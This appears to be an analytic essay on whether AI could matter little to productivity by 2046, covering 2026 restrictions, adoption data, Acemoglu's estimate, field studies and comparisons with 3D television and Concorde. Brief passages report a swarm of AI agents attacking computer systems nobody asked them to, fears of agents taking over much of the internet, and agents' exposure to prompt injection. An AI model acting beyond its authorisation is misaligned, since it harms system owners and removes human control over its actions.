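AI Impacts' own main doubt is about who stood to gain. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which utilities couldn't charge people for. AI developers already collect tens of billions of dollars a year from customers, so they have the motive and the money to fight restrictions. Norms can also break down quickly. After one journal editor broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

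### Pressure on AI in 2026

AI met a lot of political resistance in 2026, but most of it would affect only one stage, whether that is building data centres, training models, releasing them or using them.

| Measure | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Local votes on data centres | Building, in the places that voted |
| AI company leaders' calls to slow down | Training and release of the most advanced models, if anyone acts on the calls |
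| Copyright rulings | Training, by making some data costlier or illegal to use |
| Government review of new American models | Release, by about a month |
| White House Accord | Nothing directly, though auditors may influence training and release |
| Paris Call | Nothing directly, though it encourages testing |

None of these measures restricts the use of models that people already have.

The votes on data centres were the clearest sign of public opposition. Of 41 local measures on 3 November, voters favoured limits in 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones, most of them in Ohio. Three more measures, all in Maine, paused construction for only six months, and nine of the 40 results were not binding. Voters' concerns included electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction (Betz, 2026, *Data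 centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), as well as pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

The result of 40 out of 41 is a poor measure of national opinion, because votes like these tend to happen where a project has already angered people. A developer that loses a vote can also build in another county or country. But investors took the results seriously enough to sell AI shares, and local opposition can grow. Protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, and AI Impacts traces the American anti-nuclear movement to local campaigns like that one.

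The calls to slow down came from the industry itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, confirms the agreement but lists competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

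Amodei wrote that slowing down "does not mean halting model training", and he thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he proposed laws, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A two-year delay would make little difference to AI's importance by 2046.

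Copyright law has also done little to slow training so far. In September 2026 an American appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, and that two judges in California had sided with AI companies in 2025. Developers can also pay for the material they use. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, about eight days of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

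The American government has mostly preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with only a vague reference to future laws. An executive order from earlier in the year is more concrete. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order gives the government 30 days to review powerful models before release, down from 90 in a draft that the industry had opposed.

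The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is even weaker. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

### What an effective restriction would need

A restriction would have to cover most of the world economy to make AI matter little by 2046. Suppose AI would otherwise add 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth everywhere, and a ban reduces this to zero in the countries that adopt it.

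| Countries that ban AI | Approximate share of world output | Average gain worldwide (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| United States and European Union | 44% | 0.56 |
| The same plus China | 61% | 0.39 |
| The same plus Japan, India, the UK, Canada and South Korea | 75% | 0.25 |

Only the last group would bring the average below 0.3 points, the lower cut-off for the footnote outcome. If AI's potential were smaller, fewer countries would be enough to bring the average that low.

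On the same assumption, even a worldwide ban would also have to last for at least about 14 of the 20 years to 2046. If it began in 2030, it would have to continue until about 2044. That is long but not unprecedented, as AI Impacts finds that several technologies have gone undeveloped for around 50 years.

Banning only the training of new models would probably not be enough. American reactors kept running after utilities stopped ordering new ones, and today's AI models could spread through the economy for decades without improving and might still add more than 0.3 points a year. Governments would have to restrict use as well, either by banning AI from most jobs or by making it too expensive.

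Governments would also need a way to deal with model weights that people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall the files. AI Impacts argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread once it exists. Governments could still keep downloaded models out of most large businesses, because a bank or hospital has auditors, insurers and employees who might report violations. Private use would continue, but it would probably add much less to productivity.

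### How a restriction could succeed

A handful of governments could cut off the supply of the most advanced AI chips by agreeing to control two companies, TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML. Production depends on both, and ASML makes all the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Existing chips would wear out slowly, though. If one in ten failed each year, about a third would still work after ten years.

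A disaster could create the political will to stop AI. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, even though the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation. In the same year, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new reactors. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After such a disaster, the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders already wants might become popular.

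American policy has changed quickly even without such a disaster. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that Trump began his term in January 2025 by ordering officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. About 17 months later, he brought back a form of safety review.

Rules could also stop AI without a ban, by gradually making it uneconomic. Suppose a model does $50 worth of a professional's work for $2. A law requiring a licensed person to check every result might add $30, and insurance and record-keeping another $20. Using AI would then cost $52 and save no money, even though the model was as capable as before. American nuclear power stalled partly in this way, and no legislature had to vote to end it. However, the case for dropping the checks would grow stronger as models became more reliable.

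### Why it would be hard to maintain

Rivalry between countries is the most serious obstacle to stopping AI. A government that restricts AI has to worry that another will use it to build better weapons or a richer economy. Amodei wrote that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president refused such cooperation in the autumn despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, but that the two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

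A treaty might not solve this problem, because countries can cheat. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons but continued to develop them. Inspectors could spot a large data centre more easily than a small laboratory, but AI Impacts notes that they may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training a model or updating a search engine.

Enforcement would also get harder as training became cheaper. If chips kept improving at their recent rate and researchers each year halved the compute required, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $3 million in six years, which thousands of companies could afford. AI Impacts replies that a long pause would slow this progress, because money and talented people would move to other industries. That is probably right if nearly every country takes part, but if one large country stays out, its researchers could keep making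 training cheaper for everyone.

AI also differs from nuclear power in that more than a billion people use it directly, whereas few people ever had to notice whether their electricity came from a reactor. Alcohol prohibition in the United States is a better guide to what happens when a government bans something popular. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Prohibition lasted almost 14 years in one country. A ban on AI starting in 2030 would need to last about as long, but worldwide. Such a ban therefore seems unlikely unless AI first does enough harm to turn many of its users against it.

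## Whether AI could be widely tried and then little used

A technology can fade without a ban, a crash or a technical failure if people try it and find little use for it. Many people buy or visit out of curiosity at first, but most don't come back often. Outside companies that make films, games or apps for the product then earn too little and stop, which gives the remaining users even less reason to return. Eventually the manufacturer withdraws it. Sales can look healthy until quite late because they include purchases by people who tried the product and never used it again.

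### 3D television and the metaverse

Television makers brought out 3D sets in 2010, a few months after the film *Avatar* filled cinemas. According to the research firm DisplaySearch, they shipped 2.3 million sets worldwide that year, 24 million in 2011 and 41 million in 2012. But many buyers got 3D without asking for it, because manufacturers built it into most of their better sets. The Associated Press reported in 2012 that fewer than 115,000 American homes were watching a 3D channel at any given time.

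In Britain, about half of the households with a 3D set watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but far fewer watched the BBC's later 3D programmes. The sports broadcaster ESPN announced in June 2013 that it would close its 3D channel, and the BBC suspended its 3D programmes a month later. 3D sets fell from 23 per cent of American television sales in 2013 to 8 per cent in 2016. LG and Sony, the last large manufacturers to offer 3D, dropped it in 2017.

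The metaverse was meant to be a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through a headset. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the idea. Meta hoped its main virtual world, Horizon Worlds, would have 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022. It later cut that goal to 280,000 and had fewer than 200,000 users that autumn, according to internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. Most visitors didn't return after their first month, and more than half of Meta's headsets were out of use within six months of purchase. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025. In January 2026 the company cut roughly a tenth of the division's staff, closed several of its game studios and announced the end of Workrooms, its virtual office.

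With both 3D television and Meta's virtual world, the earliest warning was that people who owned the product seldom used it. Broadcasters then stopped showing 3D programs more than three years before the last big manufacturers stopped making 3D sets. Spending was a poor guide to use, since Meta's losses grew every year while its virtual world stayed nearly empty.

### Are people coming back to AI?

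CFG argues that AI differs from the metaverse partly because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. That makes AI easier to adopt, but it also makes first-time use weaker evidence that people will keep using it, because a curious person can try a chatbot without buying anything. Frequent use and payment are better evidence.

ChatGPT's growth faltered for a while. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was only approaching that number in late July 2026, according to IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026) ("ChatGPT reportedly about to pass a billion weekly users, half a year late"). The article attributes the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic and a disappointing new model. But users who switch chatbots haven't given up AI, and ChatGPT soon recovered. By early November it had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million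 more than two months before, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) ("The latest ChatGPT data"). That is a net gain of about 23 million a week, or 2 per cent of the total, so newcomers can't account for most of the use unless nearly as many people are leaving as joining.

The table adds figures on payment from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* ("ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users") and results from three American polls. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports a poll by Elon University, TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports one by the Pew Research Center, and Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports one by Epoch AI and Ipsos.

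| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 900 million (February 2026) | 1.2 billion (November 2026) |
| ChatGPT's paying users | About 59 million (February 2026) | More than 100 million (December 2026) |
| US adults who used a language model in the past week (Elon) | 52% (early 2025) | 65% (May 2026) |
| US adults who use chatbots (Pew) | 33% (2024) | 49% (2026) |
| US adults who use AI at least six days a week (Epoch AI) | 8% (March 2026) | 19% (August 2026) |

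The polls give different figures for how many people use AI, probably because their questions and samples differed. But all three show growth, and near-daily use grew fastest. The share of ChatGPT's users who pay also rose, from roughly 7 to 8 per cent. If most people were only trying AI out of curiosity, the shares of users who pay and who use it almost daily should have fallen as less enthusiastic users joined.

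OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks the longer they have been using it. This is weaker evidence, because averages for long-standing users can rise just because less interested users have left.

People are using AI more even though many are wary of it. Only 16 per cent of Americans in Pew's poll thought it would benefit society, and *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to expect harm. In the Elon University poll, 39 per cent of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, which suggests that AI would be harder to give up than 3D television was.

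### What businesses do after the trial

Use at work is shallower. *The Emerging AI ’Révolution Tranquille’ in America* (2025) found that only about 7 per cent of American firms used AI. The Census Bureau's survey, which includes many very small businesses, put the figure at around 18 per cent by early 2026, though part of the rise came from the bureau broadening its question. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the nearly 750 executives surveyed said their companies had already invested in AI.

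Firms can invest in AI without relying on it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 percentage points a year. If that rate lasted until 2046, it would fall between the two cut-offs for the footnote outcome.

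Companies have also abandoned many trials. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global, 42 per cent of companies said they had dropped most of their AI projects before putting them into use, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. These dropped projects don't necessarily mean that AI will disappoint as 3D television did, because companies run pilots partly to find out what doesn't work, and a firm that drops eight projects out of ten may rely heavily on the other two. A fall in AI spending among firms that have finished their trials would be stronger evidence, but the fast-growing revenues of AI companies suggest that spending by these firms as a whole isn't falling.

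Companies that use AI could still stop fairly easily, because they have committed less to it than companies did to earlier industrial technologies. A column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that most companies using AI rent it from outside providers and have invested little in equipment of their own. A company with a monthly AI subscription can cancel it at the next budget review, while a factory that has bought electric motors will keep using them for years.

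### Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect

The best-known quantitative case for a small effect comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, by only about 0.66 per cent over ten years.

His method rests on a simple principle. If a tenth of the economy's costs fall by 20 per cent, the economy can produce roughly 2 per cent more with the same resources. Acemoglu therefore multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect (4.6 per cent) by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4 per cent). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* splits these two numbers into four:

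0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

- **20 per cent** is the share of GDP from tasks that AI could help with or do. It comes from a 2023 study in which people and GPT-4 judged thousands of work tasks.
- **23 per cent** is the share of those tasks that companies would find it profitable to automate within ten years. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which a company had to pay for a system built specially for each task.
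- **27 per cent** is the saving in labour costs, the average from two experiments, one with writing tasks and the other in customer service.
- **53.5 per cent** is labour's share of the cost of those tasks. A 27 per cent saving on labour therefore cuts the total cost by only 14.4 per cent.

The first three inputs are now out of date. The 23 per cent figure is the most outdated, because one general model can now do thousands of different tasks and a company no longer has to build a system for each. The 27 per cent figure reflects models that helped people write a memo or answer a customer. The best models can now complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, so the saving on such tasks could be much larger. The 20 per cent figure is probably too low, because today's models can also work with images and operate a computer. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected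 Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used the same framework but estimated that AI could substantially affect about 40 per cent of GDP.

The table recalculates the estimate with higher values. The first two rows use published inputs, including those of the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and the last two use illustrative guesses for 2046. The last column converts the result into output per hour, the measure used for the footnote outcome. The conversion assumes that companies add equipment as productivity rises, so it divides the result by labour's share of income, about 0.6. It also assumes that AI adds nothing further before 2046.

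| Case | Exposed tasks | Profitable share | Labour cost saving | Total factor productivity gain | Output per hour, points a year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.06 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% | 0.54 |
| AI mainly assists people | 40% | 50% | 30% | 3.4% | 0.28 |
| AI does whole tasks and people check them | 50% | 60% | 60% | 10.3% | 0.79 |

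The last three rows use a labour share of 57 per cent. If AI assists people with their tasks, the gain is just below the lower cut-off of 0.3 points, even with AI used in half of all exposed tasks. If AI does whole tasks, the gain is well above the upper cut-off of 0.6 points. So Acemoglu's original number is too low, but his conclusion could still be roughly right if AI never does much more than speed people up. The Penn Wharton economists, who allowed adoption and savings to grow over time, also projected a small effect, with GDP about 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and just under 3 per cent higher by 2055.

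*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, makes similar calculations for the years to 2030. AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. The paper gives no single best estimate, so the range mostly shows how much the results depend on the inputs.

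Acemoglu's method leaves out effects that would lower his estimate and others that would raise it. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, explains that he distinguishes tasks that are easy to learn, because anyone can check the result, from hard ones that depend on judgement and context. The experiments behind the 27 per cent figure covered easy tasks. When Acemoglu allowed for smaller savings on hard ones, his estimate fell below 0.53 per cent. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he ignored the most important ways AI could raise productivity, especially through research. If AI helps scientists make discoveries faster, productivity can keep growing long after the savings on existing tasks are exhausted. This objection has become stronger since AI began solving famous problems in mathematics, but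 a proof may take decades to affect output, if it ever does.

### What field studies found

Field studies can measure how much time AI saves in real jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support staff as a company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Novices improved the most, while the best staff became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

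In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, with AI randomly allowed on some and forbidden on the rest. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. This is a strong reason not to rely on users' own estimates of the time they save, but the measured slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning programmers were about 18 per cent faster with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. Many programmers also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which makes the estimate less reliable but is good evidence that they wouldn't readily give the tools up.

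In a trial with more than 6,000 office workers, researchers at Microsoft and Harvard gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to a randomly chosen group. Those with the assistant spent about half an hour less a week on email and finished documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings hardly changed. Workers can change how they answer email on their own, but they need their team's agreement to hold fewer meetings.

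Labour-market studies have mostly found small effects:

| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, matched to official pay records | Time savings of about 3%, but no average effect on pay or hours larger than 1% |
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) | Payroll records of millions of American workers | Employment of people aged 22–25 in the most exposed jobs fell 13% relative to less exposed jobs |
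| Carollo and colleagues (2026) | Review of American evidence, mostly complete by June 2026 | Small and mixed effects on jobs, small effects on productivity |

The Danish study is particularly careful, but its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were widely useful. The fall in young people's employment may partly reflect other changes, such as technology firms hiring less after the pandemic. The most recent overview is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. They expect AI's eventual effects to be large and persistent, despite the small effects so far.

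Time saved on a task may not become extra output. If an accountant saves an hour a day on reports but her employer gives her no more clients, she may use the hour to check the reports again or go home earlier. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) emphasised this gap between gains on single tasks and gains across the whole economy, and warned that quality can suffer when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describe American companies' use of AI as widespread but shallow. Like METR's programmers, executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure.

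### Results on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI can do a whole job for a paying customer. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The average project had taken a person almost 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

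The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client would still reject most of the results. The index also leaves out jobs that require a lot of discussion with the client, which are probably harder for AI.

AI can become worth using well before it succeeds most of the time. Suppose a freelancer would charge $600 for a project, while an agent's attempt costs $20 and the client spends $50 worth of time checking the result. Trying the agent first saves money on average if its success rate is above 70 ÷ 600, or about 12 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, the client loses an average of $55 by trying it. At 41.3 per cent, the client saves about $178. Demand could therefore rise abruptly once success rates pass such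 a threshold, even if earlier surveys found that customers were disappointed. But if checking the result takes ten hours, as it does with some engineering work, the client may still prefer to hire a person.

### Why useful technologies can look useless at first

Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

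A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned overhead shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. At first, many owners replaced only the steam engine, using a big electric motor instead, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then put machines in the order the work required, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

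That meant rebuilding the factory, and few owners would scrap a good building and a working engine to do it. Owners also needed architects and engineers who understood the new layouts. Electric motors did not supply more than half of factory power until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster during the 1920s, and David statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

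David was responding to Robert Solow's remark about the missing productivity gains from computers, which economists call Solow's paradox. He suggested that offices were fitting new machines into old routines, as factories had around 1900. The productivity surge of the late 1990s supported his view.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later called this pattern a "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity first dips and then rises. Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million worth of goods a year. It assigns ten employees to reorganise its work around a new technology. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The ten have produced a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output. Once the reorganisation is finished and all 100 return to normal work, output might be $11.5 million, and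 measured productivity would jump.

American manufacturers showed such a dip when they adopted earlier kinds of AI, such as systems that predict when machines will fail. According to *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, adoption reduced their productivity by about 1.3 percentage points on average in the short run, with larger losses at older firms, before the more successful adopters pulled ahead. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, thinks companies are now at a similar stage with language models. According to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* ("Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to AI's future"), he explains that a model needs background information as well as ability, and that large companies often keep this information in separate systems the model can't reach.

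The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak results so far, but enthusiasts could use it to excuse any failure. Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s also paid heavily at first, and most never saw the later gains that the J-curve predicts.

### Slow diffusion or fading?

A technology can spread slowly through firms and households for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. In their example from medicine, if AI cut the time needed to find a promising drug from three years to one month, but clinical trials still took seven years, patients would wait a little over seven years instead of ten. They think the useful question is then how to make trials faster without making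 them less safe.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. They had leading AI agents carry out research projects and write papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks points to the same weakness.

Their position developed from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species, but they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. The essay therefore doesn't predict that AI will matter little, though people sometimes cite it that way, and the 2026 article calls AI transformative.

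In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) also expect long delays, although they believe AI's capabilities are exploding. They consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. That would still be at least two percentage points above the recent American rate, and a gain of that size is more than three times the upper cut-off for the footnote outcome.

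The position is persuasive for large organisations but less so for individuals, whose near-daily use of AI more than doubled in five months. Adoption also varies between places with access to the same models. Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption* discusses research on one such gap, which would be hard to explain by model quality alone.

Slow diffusion and fading can look alike in the productivity data for years, but they should differ in other ways:

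| What to observe | If AI is spreading slowly | If AI is fading | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by people who already have access | Rises | Falls after the first months | Near-daily use is rising |
| Companies building products on AI | Grow in number and revenue | Leave | Still expanding |
| Firms that have reorganised around AI | Outperform similar firms | Do no better, and some go back | Little good evidence |
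| Payment | Continues after trials end | Falls when contracts come up for renewal | Rising, though many contracts are new |

The third row matters most for productivity and has the weakest evidence. Researchers could strengthen that evidence by following pairs of similar firms over several years, where only one firm in each pair has redesigned its work.

AI could still score low in 2046 if it spreads slowly, because the footnote outcome is judged at a fixed date. Suppose AI would eventually raise output per hour by 20 per cent. If half of that gain came by 2046, it would average 0.48 percentage points a year, which is between the two cut-offs. If only a quarter came by then, it would average 0.24 points, which is below the lower one. ChatGPT will be 24 years old in 2046. Electric motors probably supplied less than a quarter of American factory power 24 years after Edison's first power stations.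 AI has spread much faster so far, partly because companies don't have to rewire their buildings to try it, but reorganising their work around it could take just as long.

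## The claim that no single bottleneck can stop AI

Chips, money, security, law and slow-moving companies could each hold AI back for years. Many people who still expect AI to transform the world argue that it differs in kind from the technologies that stalled. In their view, those technologies mostly offered one kind of performance, such as speed, so one obstacle could stop them. AI has many uses, developers can improve it in several independent ways, and it can help remove the obstacles it faces.

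This argument could support the modest conclusion that no single bottleneck can make AI unimportant, or the bolder one that no single bottleneck can limit how much AI changes the economy. It is easy to give evidence for the modest conclusion and then make forecasts that depend on the bolder one.

### Supersonic airliners

Supersonic airliners sold one kind of performance, speed. Aircraft had become faster in every decade since the Wright brothers, and by the late 1950s military jets were flying faster than sound. A British government committee estimated in 1959 that airlines might buy 150 to 500 supersonic airliners, but only 14 Concordes entered service.

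When a plane flies faster than sound, air can't move out of its way smoothly and piles up into shock waves. Making these waves takes energy and adds to the plane's drag. Supersonic travel therefore uses about five to seven times as much fuel as ordinary air travel. Concorde had to carry so much fuel that passengers and cargo made up only about 6 per cent of its weight, compared with 20 per cent for a Boeing 747. If its range had been 2 per cent shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

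The shock waves also reach the ground as a loud bang, the sonic boom. After tests over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27 per cent of residents said they could not accept repeated booms. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, which ruled out many routes airlines had hoped to fly.

When Concorde entered service in 1976, it cost twice as much to operate as a 747 and carried about a quarter as many passengers, so each seat cost roughly eight times as much to fly. Airlines had once held options on more than 100 Concordes, but only the state airlines of Britain and France took any, at a steep discount. Development had cost about five times the original estimate, and Britain would probably have withdrawn if its treaty with France had allowed it. British Airways flew each plane an average of 2.6 hours a day instead of the 7.5 it had expected. Concorde last flew in 2003.

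The American programme never got that far. Boeing wanted wings that would swing out for landing and fold back for supersonic flight, but the mechanism and the structure around it were heavy and reduced the plane's range. Making room for more fuel meant moving the hinges, which made the plane climb worse. It then needed larger engines or wings, which added more weight. Boeing gave up the swinging wings in 1968. Congress ended the funding in 1971, after the government had spent more than $800 million without getting an aircraft.

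Later attempts ran into the same problems. In the 1990s NASA and several manufacturers worked on a 300-seat supersonic airliner, but noise limits at airports kept getting stricter, and NASA cancelled the work in 1999. Start-ups are now trying again. Boom Supersonic flew a test plane faster than sound in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land. Lifting the ban opens more routes but doesn't reduce how much fuel the planes burn.

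More than one obstacle stopped supersonic airliners. Fuel use, noise and cost were all problems, though they all came from flying so fast, and a successful plane had to overcome all three at once. Passengers also had a good substitute in the ordinary jet, which flew from London to New York in about seven hours, compared with three and a half for a supersonic plane.

### How many different things AI can do

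AI has more than one use. It can prove hard theorems. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving rapidly at the programming and other work that goes into AI research. Chandra and colleagues (2026) report in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right. Google DeepMind announced in November that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success.

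A technology with this many uses can survive the loss of several. If regulators kept AI out of hospitals, programmers could still use it. But having many uses offers less protection if they all share a weakness. Expert systems for very different subjects mostly declined together because they all needed people to maintain their rules by hand. Today's AI agents also share a vulnerability to prompt injection, whether they handle invoices or medical records.

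AI's uses in 2026 also cover a narrower range of work than their variety of subjects suggests. The examples involve results that can be checked, such as whether a proof is valid, a program passes its tests, or a car part is in the right box. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. Newsroom America gives choosing a new direction for research as an example of work that is harder to train for, and much of management, teaching and negotiation is also harder to train for.

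### Several ways to improve, and what they share

Developers have at least four ways to improve a model. They can use more compute for pretraining, use more reinforcement learning, let the model reason for longer, or find better methods. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of failing over the next ten years, and the failures are independent. The chance that all four fail is then the product of their separate chances:

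0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.8 per cent

Developers have already switched between these methods in practice. While OpenAI's pretraining was stalled, its models kept improving through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, but all four methods need chips and money. Even researchers looking for better methods need compute to test their ideas. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that a shared cause, such as a long interruption to chip production or investment, stops every method at once. The chance that they all fail is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or 10.7 per cent.

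| Number of methods | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with a 10% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 10.0% |

Having eight training methods instead of four makes it more than 100 times less likely that all of them fail if their failures are independent, but hardly changes the likelihood if a single cause could make them all fail. After the first few methods, a second supply of advanced chips would protect AI more than a fifth way to train models.

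The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and most shared causes would slow AI for some years without stopping it for good. Better methods are the least exposed of the four, because researchers can sometimes get more out of the chips they already have. Even so, anyone who multiplies small chances together to show that AI can't stall is assuming that the four would fail independently, when the main danger is a shared cause that affects several of them at once.

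When AI has to meet several conditions at once, the chance of meeting them all can be low even if each is likely to be met. For example, a hospital will let an agent update patients' records only if the agent is accurate, secure, legal and affordable. If each condition has an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Supersonic airliners also had to meet several conditions at once, since a quieter plane was no use if it couldn't cross the Atlantic.

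Having several ways to improve therefore protects AI well against a technical stall, but it does less to ensure that people will rely on AI. Its many uses help more with that, because an agent that fails one of the conditions in a hospital may meet all of them in a software company.

### AI that does AI research

Unlike Concorde, AI can do part of the work of building its successors. If that part becomes large enough, progress could speed up even if money and staff grow slowly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published evidence on this in 2026 and came to different conclusions.

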